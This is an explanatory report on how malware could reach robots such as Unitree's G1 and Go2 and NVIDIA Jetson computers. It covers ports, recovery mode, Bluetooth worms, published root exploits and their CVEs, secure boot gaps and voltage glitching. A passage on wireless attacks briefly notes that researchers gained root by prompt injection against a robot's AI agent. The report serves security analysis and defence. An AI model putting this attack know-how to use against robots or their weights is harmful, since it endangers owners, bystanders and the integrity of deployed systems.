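Robots built for developers need some way for a developer to log in. On a G1, this is an Ethernet socket. On the AGX Orin kit, a single USB cable to a PC can carry an emulated network link, serial link and storage drive. According to OE4T, a community project that maintains Linux software for these boards, a board running its version automatically assigns the PC a network address and starts a login service on the serial link. An infected laptop could therefore start trying passwords within seconds of being connected, without its owner doing anything else.

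A network connection does not by itself give access to files. But if every robot of a model has the same password, anyone who learns it can log in to any of them. Huang and colleagues list a fixed password for remote login among the Go2's flaws. An attacker may not need a password if the middleware accepts commands from any computer on the network, or if one of the robot's network services has an exploitable error.

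This is the easiest route into the robot for malware on a laptop that somebody connects in good faith. It needs no special hardware and works while the robot is running with its case closed. A manufacturer can make the route harder to use by giving each robot its own password, switching off unused services and requiring the middleware to verify who is sending commands.

### Serial and debug ports

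A serial port sends data one bit at a time and is simple enough to work when most of the computer does not. Engineers use it to read the messages a machine sends as it starts up. On the AGX Orin kit, a PC connected to a separate micro-USB socket can display these messages and open a terminal for typing commands.

On a running robot, the terminal should require a password, but a manufacturer may have left it open for testing. Restarting the robot can give more access, because some bootloaders wait briefly for a key press before starting the operating system. Anyone who presses a key during that wait may be able to change how the robot starts, before the operating system's passwords apply. Manufacturers can protect the bootloader with a password or switch off its serial input.

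Other debug contacts connect directly to the processor and can let an engineer pause it and change its memory. These are normally on the circuit board, so an attacker would have to open the robot. Huang and colleagues report that unprotected development ports on the Go2 let someone extract all the firmware and modify it. A manufacturer can disable such contacts before selling the robot, although this makes later repairs harder.

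### Recovery mode

Recovery mode lets engineers repair a computer whose stored software is missing or damaged. To enter it on the AGX Orin kit, somebody holds down a button while resetting the board or switching it on. The chip then waits for a PC to send software over the USB cable instead of starting the operating system. NVIDIA's *Device Recovery Mode*, written for the company's vehicle computers, lists three uses: loading software updates, running self-tests and burning fuses, which permanently changes settings in the chip.

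A person who can use recovery mode may not need a password or a software flaw, because the operating system that checks passwords is not running. Unless the chip blocks unapproved software, that person could replace the operating system, the inference runtime and the weights. The attack requires a restart and access to a button or its equivalent, which a manufacturer can put behind a cover. It is also hard to hide on a working humanoid, because the computer can't do its normal job while in recovery mode.

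### Can a charger do any of this?

A contact that carries only power cannot load a file or type a command, because it has no data wires and the robot's software does not interpret the power supply as instructions. Many charging docks use plain metal contacts of this kind. But both USB-C ports on the AGX Orin kit accept power and carry data, so a device that powers the board through either port can also present itself as a USB device. Some batteries and docks also have data contacts, often to report the charge level, and only the wiring diagram or a test can show whether a particular one does.

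Power alone can still leak information. Spolaor, Abudahi and Moonsamy (2016), in *No Free Charge Theorem*, built an Android app that sent contacts' phone numbers and pictures out through a charging cable. The app had to be on the phone already, so this method could not be used to install malware. *GhostTalk* (2022) describes how an attacker can eavesdrop on a charging phone's audio by measuring its power use. It also describes attacks on phones' voice systems using malicious cables, but these relied on the charging port's audio function, not on power alone. A robot that takes spoken orders might have the same weakness if its port accepts a headset.

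According to *GhostTalk*, earlier researchers used malicious chargers that carry data to put malware on iPhones and iPads. About a decade ago, phone makers responded by making phones prompt the user for permission before opening a data connection. Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues (2025) bypassed this prompt in *ChoiceJacking*. The defence assumed that a charger could not produce taps or keystrokes while requesting the connection, but their charger did so and approved the connection without the user.

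The researchers, at Graz University of Technology, reached pictures, documents and app data on every phone and tablet they tested, from eight manufacturers. Communications of the ACM reports that they tested 11 devices. The attack worked on locked devices from two of the manufacturers, but the others had to be unlocked. According to heise online's *ChoiceJacking*, it failed if the phone was off or had not been unlocked since its last restart. The request appeared on the screen for 0.07 seconds. Tom's Guide's *New ChoiceJacking attack lets hackers steal data from your phone* reports that Apple and Google have since added protections, including a PIN or password requirement in iOS 18.4.

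These results do not transfer directly to robots, because the attack bypasses a confirmation prompt that most robots don't have. A robot with a combined power and data port may accept a keyboard or a network adapter immediately. A malicious charger would then need one less step than on a phone, but it would still have to exploit one of the other weaknesses to gain control.

### How long is "brief"?

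The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. In practice, the older USB 2.0 standard typically transfers 40 megabytes (MB) a second, and a good USB 3 connection can reach 400. A serial link is far slower. NVIDIA lists the one on its AGX Orin kit at 115,200 bits a second, or about 11,520 bytes a second at the usual ten bits per byte.

| Size | At 40 MB/s | At 400 MB/s | Over the serial link |
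|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB, such as a small malware program | 0.025 seconds | 0.0025 seconds | 87 seconds |
| 50 MB, such as a large program or a small model | 1.25 seconds | 0.125 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 4 gigabytes (GB), such as the weights of a large model | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 days |

Copying therefore rarely limits an attack over USB or Ethernet. The robot's storage may be slower than the cable. If it writes 100 MB a second, 4 GB takes 40 seconds however fast the connection is. Logging in takes a few seconds with the right password and may never succeed without it. A restart can take a minute or more, and the attacker may have to wait for the robot to be idle. Breaking in can take longest, as it did in Belgrade, where the attackers needed four minutes to get root access. Copying a 1 MB program at 40 MB a second would have added a fortieth of a second.

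An attacker can also avoid most of the copying. A walking controller's settings file may be only a few kilobytes, so changing it takes almost no time once the attacker has permission to write to it. The attacker can also copy a 1 MB program that downloads a 4 GB model later, over the robot's own internet connection if it has one.

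## Has anyone infected a robot or taken it over through its ports?

Security researchers looking for flaws to report have taken control of several commercial robots. On one humanoid, connecting an Ethernet cable while the robot was running was enough. The evidence is stronger from researchers who ran their own programs on a robot than from those who only copied its storage and inferred what an attacker could do next.

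### Root on a running G1 over Ethernet

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways of getting root access on a G1-EDU, one of which works over Ethernet. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) traces the flaw to the robot's chatbot, which accepts uploaded files of background knowledge. The program that saves these files barely checks their names, and a name can include a path to another folder, so an attacker can put a file in a folder whose contents another service runs as root.

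INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, describes two more weaknesses that make the attack possible. A network service on the robot passes outside messages to the middleware without requiring a login, and any program on the robot can read an encryption key that should be secret.

The attacker needs no password and does not have to restart the robot or open its case. Paganini counts five middleware messages in all, so the exchange probably takes seconds. This is the closest match so far to a computer briefly plugged into a working robot. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, says that the same attack also works without a cable, over the robot's own Wi-Fi network.

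Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian news report, says the attack gives root access on PC1, the G1's motion-control computer, which also runs the camera and speakers. It also says Laflamme reproduced his findings on four robots. Keeping customers' programs on PC2 therefore doesn't protect against this attack. A program with root access can also save itself to the robot's storage and stay there after somebody unplugs the cable.

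Malware written to target the G1 could carry out the attack from a developer's Windows or Linux laptop once the laptop's owner connected it to the robot, so the attacker would not need a specially prepared device.

Хакер lists the affected versions as hardware 1.0 with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1-EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in the company's other robots.

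### A robot dog that ran programs sent to it

Laflamme had already found a similar weakness in the Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a service on the robot dog that runs small programs its owner has made. On firmware 1.1.7, the service also accepted a Python program from anyone who could publish on the right DDS channel, and ran it as root. Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, tied their program to a button combination on the dog's handheld controller so that it could run whenever somebody pressed those buttons. Laflamme says this made their access persistent.

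Unitree had closed these channels on the ordinary Go2 by version 1.1.11, and the attack stopped working there. The two researchers got root access again, this time with a phone as the external computer, by altering the action programs stored in Unitree's Android app.

Unitree's security team confirmed that the DDS attack still worked on the EDU version of 1.1.11. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave the flaw in that version because of what its customers need from it. The EDU robot is made for people who want to run their own code on it, which makes it hard to keep other people's code out.

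### Reading out a Go2's storage over USB

Huang and colleagues used a method that bypasses the running software. The Go2's main computer has a Rockchip processor, like the G1's. When the computer is in recovery mode, a PC can access its storage chip directly over USB. The researchers used a freely available program to list and copy every partition, or section, of the storage, including the bootloader, operating system, recovery system and user data. The robot required no password or other authorisation.

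Huang and colleagues demonstrated that complete read-out. The copy would help an attacker a good deal, because it includes passwords, encryption keys and the programs that control the robot, and the attacker can search those programs for more flaws at leisure. Huang and colleagues also say that recovery mode permits writing, so an attacker could install a modified system that survives restarts. They state this as a consequence and do not report having done it.

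The inference is reasonable. According to Debian's manual page *rkdeveloptool(1)*, the program they used can write to a Rockchip device's storage as well as read it. Laflamme also installed different firmware on his Go2 using a recovery script from a community of Unitree enthusiasts.

Neither fact shows whether a Go2 would start an operating system that an attacker had altered. Huang and colleagues say that the robot did not enforce secure boot, but reading out the storage cannot test this, because the check happens when the computer starts. If Laflamme installed a version that Unitree had released, it could have passed a signature check that an altered version would fail.

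It is also unclear whether Huang and colleagues had to open the robot's case. They write that they connected over USB, but not where the socket was or how they put the board into recovery mode. For a related mode on another Rockchip board, Radxa's *Enter Maskrom Mode* tells users to hold down a button on the board while switching on the power, then attach the cable. If the Go2 needs something similar, the attack would interrupt the robot's work and might require opening the case. Until someone reports how it was done, the study is better evidence about attacks by someone who can restart or open the robot than about attacks by a visitor who can only plug in a cable.

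The G1 has 32 GB of storage, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025). Copying all of it at 40 MB a second would take a little over 13 minutes. Overwriting a few megabytes would take a fraction of a second, so an attacker who had already studied a copy from another robot of the same model could be much quicker.

### Under the G1's chest cover

The G1's outer shell hid all its circuit boards. When Mayoral-Vilches took the robot apart, he found rows of small push-fit connectors under the chest cover, and somebody could attach a malicious device to these connectors. Important chips there had no tamper-evident packaging. He and his two co-authors also list serial contacts that anybody can reach once the case is open, and unused contacts for a debugging connector.

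He doubts that secure boot on the G1 would reliably stop altered software. The makers of the robot's RK3588 chip have published little about how its secure boot works, and outsiders who studied one of the chip's start-up components found gaps in the chain of checks. Some versions of U-Boot, a common bootloader, also have a flaw that can let code in a manipulated file system run before the checks begin. His doubts are not based on an attempt to start altered software on a G1, and the U-Boot flaw matters only if the robot has an affected version.

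The teardown doesn't show that anybody got in through a port, either. Mayoral-Vilches extracted the robot's complete file system but withheld how he first gained access. He, Makris and Finisterre report in a shorter paper that a flaw in the Bluetooth connection can provide that access.

Some of his findings favour Unitree. The G1 sets new passwords each time it starts, so an attacker could not look up a factory password. He calls the robot's security design probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot. When comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, he also credits it with having no built-in secrets, but this seems to contradict his finding that every G1 has the same key for one layer of its encryption.

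On some robots, an internal port is almost as easy to reach as an external one. Valetudo's *Dreame rooting and installation* explains how owners of Dreame robot vacuum cleaners can get root access to them. The debug connector on the round models is under a plastic cover that comes off with a pry tool or bare fingers. On one of the D-shaped models, the owner takes out the dustbin and opens a rubber flap. This is not an infection, because the owners are deliberately modifying their own machines, but somebody else could use the same connector.

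### Older attacks on other makers' robots

Many of these studies use Unitree robots partly because they are affordable and easy to obtain, which is why Huang and colleagues chose one. Unitree's frequent appearance in the research doesn't mean other makers' robots are safer.

In 2017 Quarta and colleagues published *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, a study of a factory arm. Operators control such arms with a pendant, a handheld unit with a screen and buttons. The pendant's software had no digital signature, so anyone who could replace it could make the screen show, for example, that the motors were off when they were on. Mayoral-Vilches cites the study as a case where hands-on work uncovered hidden access and ways around the login that no theoretical model would have predicted.

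A year later the security company IOActive demonstrated ransomware, malware that disables a machine until its owner pays, for SoftBank's humanoid robots NAO and Pepper. Pepper worked in shops and hotels. The researchers reached the robot over a network, so a cable would have helped only as one way to join that network. The CVE catalogue also has a 2026 entry, CVE-2026-8153, for Universal Robots, whose arms work beside people in factories.

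### Is a cable the easiest way in?

An attacker often doesn't need to touch the robot, because some attacks work by radio. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth connection through which owners give a Unitree robot their Wi-Fi details. The robot passed the network name and password, unchecked, to a script running as root, so an attacker could enter text that the script would run as a command. Unitree had encrypted the connection but used the same key for every robot, so an attacker needed to find the key only once.

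The affected models include the G1, the Go2, the larger humanoid H1 and the larger robot dog B2, which share a code base according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). One mistake in the shared firmware therefore exposed several products.

Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help, which would make the malware a worm. IEEE Spectrum, which reported the warning in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, called UniPwn the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that it knew of, although IOActive's ransomware was arguably the first. Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*.

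In a December demonstration at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, a hijacked robot took over a second one that was offline, according to press accounts. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), written for investors, describes a G1 that struck a mannequin on the head after a single spoken command, and an attack that then spread to other robots nearby. These are second-hand descriptions of a stage demonstration, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the attack works.

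The general claim that Unitree's robots had several wireless weaknesses has better support. In a talk listed by CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao report attacks through Bluetooth, a long-range radio link, the video and control connection, and the cloud service. They also gained root access by prompt injection, in which they gave the robot's AI agent input that it treated as instructions.

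Other devices can still reach an offline robot if its Bluetooth is on. People had to carry Stuxnet across an air gap, whereas an infected robot could spread malware to another robot by walking past it.

#### Laflamme's Bluetooth attack

The second attack that Laflamme published in August 2026 also starts with Bluetooth. A G1-EDU would send its encrypted key to any nearby device that requested it, without pairing. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network they controlled.

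Getting root access required another flaw. The robot's Bluetooth program reserved 500 bytes of memory for some incoming data but did not stop longer data from overwriting the memory next to it. To exploit this reliably, Laflamme needed the program's memory address, which Linux varies. He used the chatbot flaw to find it.

The Bluetooth attack was therefore much harder to build than the Ethernet one, and Laflamme's version also depended on the same chatbot flaw. It is still more convenient for an attacker standing near a robot, because it needs no cable and the robot doesn't have to be left unattended. Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the Ethernet one, which may mean the Bluetooth attack worried the company more.

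Laflamme also made the attack spread from one G1 to another. He tested this on only two robots in one room, so the test shows that such a worm can work but not how far it would spread in a warehouse. His exact method no longer works, because in July 2026 Unitree began checking who owns a robot before its cloud service returns the key. An attacker now needs an account linked to that robot, or a key obtained earlier.

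Most laptops also have Bluetooth, so an infected laptop might attack a robot across the room without being plugged in. An investigator who finds malware on a robot therefore cannot assume that it came through the last cable attached.

#### Which flaws have been fixed?

Laflamme reports the status of fixes for the Go2. The Hacker News and Хакер report it for the G1-EDU, as of the end of August and early September 2026.

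| Flaw | Way in | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 accepts programs over DDS (CVE-2026-27509) | A network connection to the robot | Fixed in version 1.1.13, but probably not for the EDU version |
| Go2 runs altered programs from the phone app (CVE-2026-27510) | The owner's app | Fixed in version 1.1.13 |
| G1-EDU chatbot upload (CVE-2026-76639) | Ethernet or the robot's own Wi-Fi | Unitree has prepared patches for most of the problems, with no confirmed public version |
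| G1-EDU Bluetooth attack (CVE-2026-76640) | Bluetooth, plus the robot's key | Cloud service fixed; no confirmed public version of the robot's firmware |

Unitree could fix its cloud service on its own, but a firmware fix protects a robot only once it is installed there. The cloud fix also doesn't address the chatbot flaw, which is entirely inside the robot. The flaws most useful to malware on a connected laptop therefore have no confirmed fix on EDU robots, which are the ones developers plug their laptops into.

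### The manufacturer's update servers

An attacker who took over a manufacturer's update server could send malware to every connected robot at once, without a cable or Bluetooth, unless the robots accept only updates signed with a key kept off the server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed that programs on the G1 connect to outside servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnect by themselves if the link drops. One of them handles updates. Unitree sent out the Go2 repairs through over-the-air updates in February 2026.

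Nobody has shown this with Unitree's servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to log in to the message servers anonymously, but the servers rejected the attempt. They then prepared to log in with a certificate, a digital identity document, but stopped for ethical reasons. Even a successful login would not have proved that they could distribute an update.

This route can also involve a cable. Developers who follow Hugging Face's guide share their laptop's internet connection with the G1, so the robot's traffic to every server passes through the laptop. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's chat and video programs did not check the certificates that servers use to identify themselves, so malware on the laptop might be able to pose as one of those servers. They do not report the same flaw in the connection used for updates.

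### How much work does it take?

Laflamme and Ruikai received their Go2 on 24 October 2025 and discovered the DDS flaw two days later. They had a head start because other enthusiasts had already worked out how to install older firmware and log in. Paganini reports that the G1, a $20,000 robot, took about three months of work, again with help from earlier research into Unitree's encryption. That effort is about a tenth of the lower end of Symantec's estimate for Stuxnet, although Stuxnet did far more once it was inside.

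Both projects built on earlier published work, and their own reports make similar work easier for others. An attacker who wants only to infect one laboratory's G1 running old firmware may not have to discover anything new.

AI tools may make such attacks even easier. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an AI agent for security testing on the G1's own processor. The agent listed the robot's connections, confirmed that the UniPwn flaw made the robot easy to break into, and planned possible attacks on the manufacturer's servers. This shows that an agent can do much of the routine preparation for an attack, and that an infected robot could be used to attack other computers.

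The test is weaker evidence about how much effort the agent saves an attacker. The agent confirmed a flaw that people had already found, it prepared attacks on the servers but did not carry them out, and the researchers did not measure how long the same work would have taken without it. Alias Robotics, which Mayoral-Vilches founded, develops the agent. But the test dates from 2025, so it probably understates how much such a tool could help an attacker now.

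## Does secure boot prevent it?

Secure boot prevents some of these infections because it is designed to stop a machine from starting an altered bootloader or operating system. Huang and colleagues report that the Go2 does not enforce it. A working check would make write access to that robot's storage far less useful to an attacker. Secure boot would not have stopped Laflamme's Ethernet attack on the G1, because that attack went through programs that were already running.

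### A chain that starts in the chip

Any program can check the signature of the program that runs after it. The difficulty is the first program, because an attacker who can replace it can simply leave out the check. Secure boot therefore begins with code that nobody can rewrite. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes the sequence on the company's Jetson computers, the family that includes the second computer in a G1-EDU. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

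1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program, the boot ROM, which is part of the chip itself.
2. The boot ROM reads the bootloader from storage, along with a signature and the public key for checking it. It computes a hash of the key and compares the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
3. If the two hashes match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. If either check fails, the start-up stops.
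4. The last part of the bootloader is UEFI, a standard type of start-up firmware that most PCs also have. It uses a separate set of keys to check the Linux kernel before running it.

The hash in the fuses matters because anybody can make a pair of keys. An attacker could alter the bootloader, sign it with their own secret key and supply the matching public key, and the signature would be valid. But the hash of that public key would not match the one in the fuses.

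A fuse is a tiny element on the chip that stores one bit. It starts as 0, and burning it permanently changes it to 1. In NVIDIA's example, a group of fuses with the value 1 (binary 001) can be changed to 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not to 4 (100), because the last bit can't return to 0. Burning one particular fuse also blocks nearly all later changes, which stops an attacker from corrupting the stored hash by burning more of its bits.

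### The robot's maker has to switch it on

A Jetson ships with these checks off. NVIDIA can't switch them on in advance, because the keys have to belong to the company that builds the robot and signs its software. That company has to generate the keys, burn the fuses and reinstall the software in signed form. Until it does, the computer will start whatever software is in its storage.

Secure boot gives no protection if its setup is incomplete, as the developer AFR found on an Orin NX, the same module as in the G1-EDU. In *Does not burning security_mode keep secure boot disable*, a discussion on NVIDIA's forum, AFR describes burning the hash of the key but not the fuses that complete the process. AFR then installed unsigned start-up software, expecting the board to reject it, but the board started normally. NVIDIA's staff at first doubted this, then checked internally and confirmed that the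 chip verifies no signatures in that state. After AFR burned one more fuse, the start-up log showed a successful signature check.

On some set-ups the bootloader loads the kernel from the ordinary file system. NVIDIA's staff also pointed out in the same discussion that the key in the fuses does not protect files there. A manufacturer has to enable the UEFI checks as well.

Manufacturers have reasons to hesitate before enabling secure boot. A mistake in programming the fuses is permanent, and a company that loses its only signing key can no longer update the robots that depend on it. Customers who buy a robot for development may also want to install their own operating system, which a fully locked computer would prevent.

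### Signed updates and old versions

A robot that accepts only signed updates checks each file during installation to keep an attacker from passing off malware as a new version. Malware that already has root access can bypass this check by writing straight to storage, so the robot also needs secure boot, which runs a similar check at every start.

Neither check stops an attacker from installing old firmware. Its signature remains valid even if the manufacturer has since found a serious flaw in it, so an attacker could reinstall it and use the flaw. Enthusiasts have installed older firmware on the Go2.

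The usual defence is a version counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 5, the robot refuses version 4 even if it has a valid signature. The counter has to be kept where an attacker cannot reset it, such as in fuses or protected storage.

A manufacturer can also cancel, or revoke, the key that signed the old versions. NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* describes this process on the IGX Orin, an industrial computer related to the Jetson. The IGX Orin holds three keys and accepts software signed with any key that the manufacturer hasn't revoked. The last key can't be revoked, so the manufacturer can do this only twice. The newer Jetson Thor has 16 keys, and 15 of them can be revoked. Once a key is revoked, the computer rejects everything signed with it, including good versions, so the manufacturer must first re-sign the current software with another key. Revocation is therefore better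 suited to dealing with a stolen key than to routine updates.

### Do the checks reach the weights?

Secure boot usually doesn't prevent this unless the manufacturer extends its checks beyond the kernel, where the sequence described above ends. Linux opens the inference runtime, settings and weights later as ordinary files, so a robot can pass every start-up check with an altered weights file.

Texas Instruments' guide *Secure Boot* recommends a Linux feature called dm-verity, which can close this gap. Dm-verity divides a storage area into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and records a hash of each. It then groups those hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until a single top hash covers everything. A 4 GB weights file has almost a million blocks, but Linux needs to compute only about four hashes to check any one of them. If the manufacturer signs the top hash, changing a single weight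 makes the check fail when Linux reads that part of the file.

The protected area has to be read-only, so a robot that learns in use, or whose owner installs new models every week, would need to keep some weights outside it. Texas Instruments also lists several openings that can undo the whole chain if a manufacturer leaves them in a finished product, including debugging options and a bootloader that tries another way of starting when the normal one fails.

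Disk encryption protects the files differently, by scrambling the storage with a secret key. Somebody who removes the drive or copies it over a cable gets unreadable data, and an attacker who overwrites part of it without the key produces gibberish instead of a working program. *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, a news report from the Moldovan site Deschide.md, describes a case without encryption, in which Ukrainian specialists recovered a Jetson Orin from a Russian attack drone and could read its software and stored images.

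A robot has to start without anyone typing a password, so the key to its encrypted storage must be available inside it. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* (published by the security company ONEKEY, September 2026) explains how NVIDIA's Jetson handles this. The first time a Jetson starts, it encrypts its main storage area with a key from a small program in a protected part of the processor. Even the person who installed the software doesn't see the key. At each later start, a script gets the key from that program and unlocks the storage. The program should then stop providing the key until the next restart.

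While the robot is running, though, Linux decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. Malware with root access can therefore read and change the weights as if they were unencrypted.

### Malware that arrives after start-up

Secure boot checks programs before they first run after a restart but does not monitor them afterwards. Even a perfect signature check would therefore have missed Laflamme's attacks on the G1-EDU.

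An attack over USB can get past secure boot in the same way. Root.cz's *USB2Shell*, a Czech news report, describes a flaw that lets a prepared device run a command as root on a Linux computer, even when nobody is logged in and without anyone confirming anything. The kernel does not properly check the length of some replies from storage devices. The researchers used this to read a little of the kernel's memory and overwrite one byte, which was enough to take over a PC running Debian, a version of Linux. The attack happens while the kernel automatically scans the new device, so it needs only a connection to a running machine.

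The flaw affects kernels from version 6.5 onwards that support USB storage, and the developers have fixed it in current versions. Version 6.5 came out in 2023, so a G1 running Ubuntu 20.04 probably has an older kernel without this flaw. But old software is a poor defence because it has other flaws.

New flaws also keep appearing in the software that handles a robot's data. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that on 24 November NVIDIA disclosed ten flaws affecting Jetson and IGX computers. The only critical one is in a set of video-processing tools and could let an attacker run code.

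Secure boot can still limit how long such an infection lasts. Malware that exists only in memory disappears when the robot restarts, so to survive it has to change something in storage that the robot will run again. If secure boot's checks cover every program file, the change makes the next check fail, and the attacker has to break in again. If the checks stop at the kernel, as they often do, malware can save itself as an ordinary file that the approved operating system will run at every startup.

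### The flaws in NVIDIA's Jetson computers

NVIDIA has had to repair the Jetson's start-up software several times since February 2025. Most of the flaws described here require physical access. Those flaws matter mainly on robots whose makers have turned on secure boot, because without it an attacker with physical access may not need to exploit a flaw.

#### Recovery mode, February 2025

On a Jetson with burned fuses, recovery mode should accept only software signed with the right key. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), a flaw in the UEFI firmware let someone with physical access but no account on the machine load untrusted code through recovery mode. That person could then run programs and alter data. heise online's *AI platforms* misprints the flaw's number as CVE-2025-0148.

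This requires a restart as well as a connection, because the computer has to enter recovery mode. If the manufacturer put the recovery button or the USB socket inside the case, the attacker would also have to open the robot.

GCVE lists only the larger AGX Orin and the IGX Orin as affected. In *Impact of cve-2024-0148 on NVidia Orin NX and Orin Nano*, another forum discussion, NVIDIA staff said that the whole Orin family needed the update. A G1-EDU owner who relied on the official list could therefore have wrongly concluded that the robot was safe. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 7.6 out of 10 and records no known attacks using it.

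In October 2025 NVIDIA fixed another weakness in the same firmware. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* describes it as improper authentication in UEFI. The weakness affected Orin computers on version 35.6.2 and earlier.

#### Start-up instructions, March 2026

When the bootloader starts Linux, it passes a line of text with instructions, such as which drive to use. Linux then uses a temporary set of files called the initrd to prepare the computer before the main storage is available. NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, describes a flaw (CVE-2026-24154) that could let somebody with physical access insert incorrect instructions that the initrd would act on. Possible results include running code with higher privileges and changing data.

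Linux reads these instructions only when it starts, so this attack would also require a restart, and the attacker would need to reach the bootloader through an external port.

NVIDIA disclosed a related flaw on the same day. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) explains that the initrd failed to disable the program that provides the disk key, so an attacker who got in could learn the key. A third entry from that year, NVD's *CVE-2026-24148*, describes an insecure default setting that could expose encrypted data. Encryption was on in both cases, and the weaknesses were in the software around it.

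#### NVIDIA's own script, September 2026

NVIDIA's script for unlocking the encrypted storage is in the initrd. It reads a small settings file that specifies what to unlock. Kaiser found that the script ran part of this file as a command. The file was unsigned and on an unencrypted part of the drive, so anyone who could write to it could run commands as root. The program that supplies the disk key was still running at that point, so the attacker could also get the key.

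Secure boot made no difference, because the script was exactly the one NVIDIA had supplied and its signature was valid.

The attacker has to place the altered settings file on the drive, change a start-up option and restart the computer. Kaiser confirmed that this works on a device already in use with an encrypted drive. If the attacker can do all of this through external ports, connecting to the robot and restarting it is enough. Otherwise, they have to open the robot and take out the drive to write the file, which seems more likely for a stranger with no access to the running system.

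ONEKEY reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 20 May 2026 and published it on 3 September. NVIDIA's fix checks the format of each setting and no longer runs settings as commands. For owners who cannot update yet, Kaiser recommends password-protecting the start-up menu and removing the pause during which someone can open it. He adds that a manufacturer facing skilled attackers must also burn its own encryption key into the fuses, because an attacker could directly replace the stored start-up options on a device that uses NVIDIA's default key.

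The table lists versions of Jetson Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for these computers. The source for the March 2026 fixed versions is the UAE Cyber Security Council.

| Flaw | Computers | Affected versions | Fixed in | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148 | Orin | Before 35.6.1 and 36.4.3 | 35.6.1, 36.4.3 | Restart |
| CVE-2026-24154 | Xavier, Orin, Thor | Before 35.6.4 and 36.5; also 38.2 | 35.6.4, 36.5, 38.4 | Restart |
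| ONEKEY's bypass | Xavier, Orin, Thor | 35.6.4, 36.5.0, 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0, 39.2.0 | 35.6.5, 36.5.2, 39.2.1; none for the 38 series at publication | Restart, or opened robot |

ONEKEY lists all three versions that fixed the March flaw as vulnerable, so an owner who had installed every update in April was still exposed. The 38 series for Jetson Thor modules had no repaired version when Kaiser published the details. An attacker could also try to reinstall a vulnerable version that the robot's maker had signed, unless the robot refuses old versions.

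### What it took to get past Tesla's check

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, runs on a computer that thoroughly verifies its software. At a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin showed how they had gained root access to it by making the chip malfunction while it was checking the software's signatures. They found no mistake in the signatures themselves.

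The method is called voltage glitching. If a processor's supply voltage drops for a moment, the processor can skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If that happens while it is checking a signature, it may accept software it should reject.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* describes how the researchers studied the design of a third-generation Autopilot computer. A separate security processor inside the main chip checks the software, and it has its own power line, which made it easier to disturb. The researchers built a circuit to short that line briefly and had to modify the board several times without making it unstable. Getting the right shape of voltage drop took several months.

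They also had to find the right moment. By watching signals from the board as it started, they narrowed it down to a window of 25 microseconds, or 40,000 of the chip's clock cycles. After many hours of attempts, they got the chip to accept a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login, in place of Tesla's locked-down one. The researchers could then copy software and user data, including video from the car's cameras, as well as a key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers.

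Keysight argues that the researchers spent more time than they needed, and that a professional laboratory could easily repeat the result with commercial equipment. Keysight sells test equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but a later result supports part of it.

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked the next generation of the Autopilot computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. The attack was mostly the same, and they found no new protection against it, although they had to remove more components from the board. Their slides show why one fault is enough. Tesla's chip holds the hash of a root certificate, which approves the keys that sign everything else. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and disturbed the chip as it compared the hashes. The remaining checks then worked normally and approved whatever the researchers had signed.

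They succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so once everything was ready, they succeeded about every six seconds on average. They tested only one chip, and another might need different timing.

Nearly all the work in this attack is therefore preparation. A visitor with a cable could not have done any of it through an external port, and even someone using a finished method would have to remove the computer from the car, take parts off the board and wire in the equipment. Laflamme got root access on a running G1 with five network messages, so an attacker has good reason to look for a flaw in the running software first.

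The newer Autopilot computer also encrypts Tesla's model weights and decrypts them only in protected memory attached to its neural-network processor. Kühnapfel and colleagues say an attacker could still extract the key to the weights. They consider the chip's most basic keys safe because software never handles them directly.

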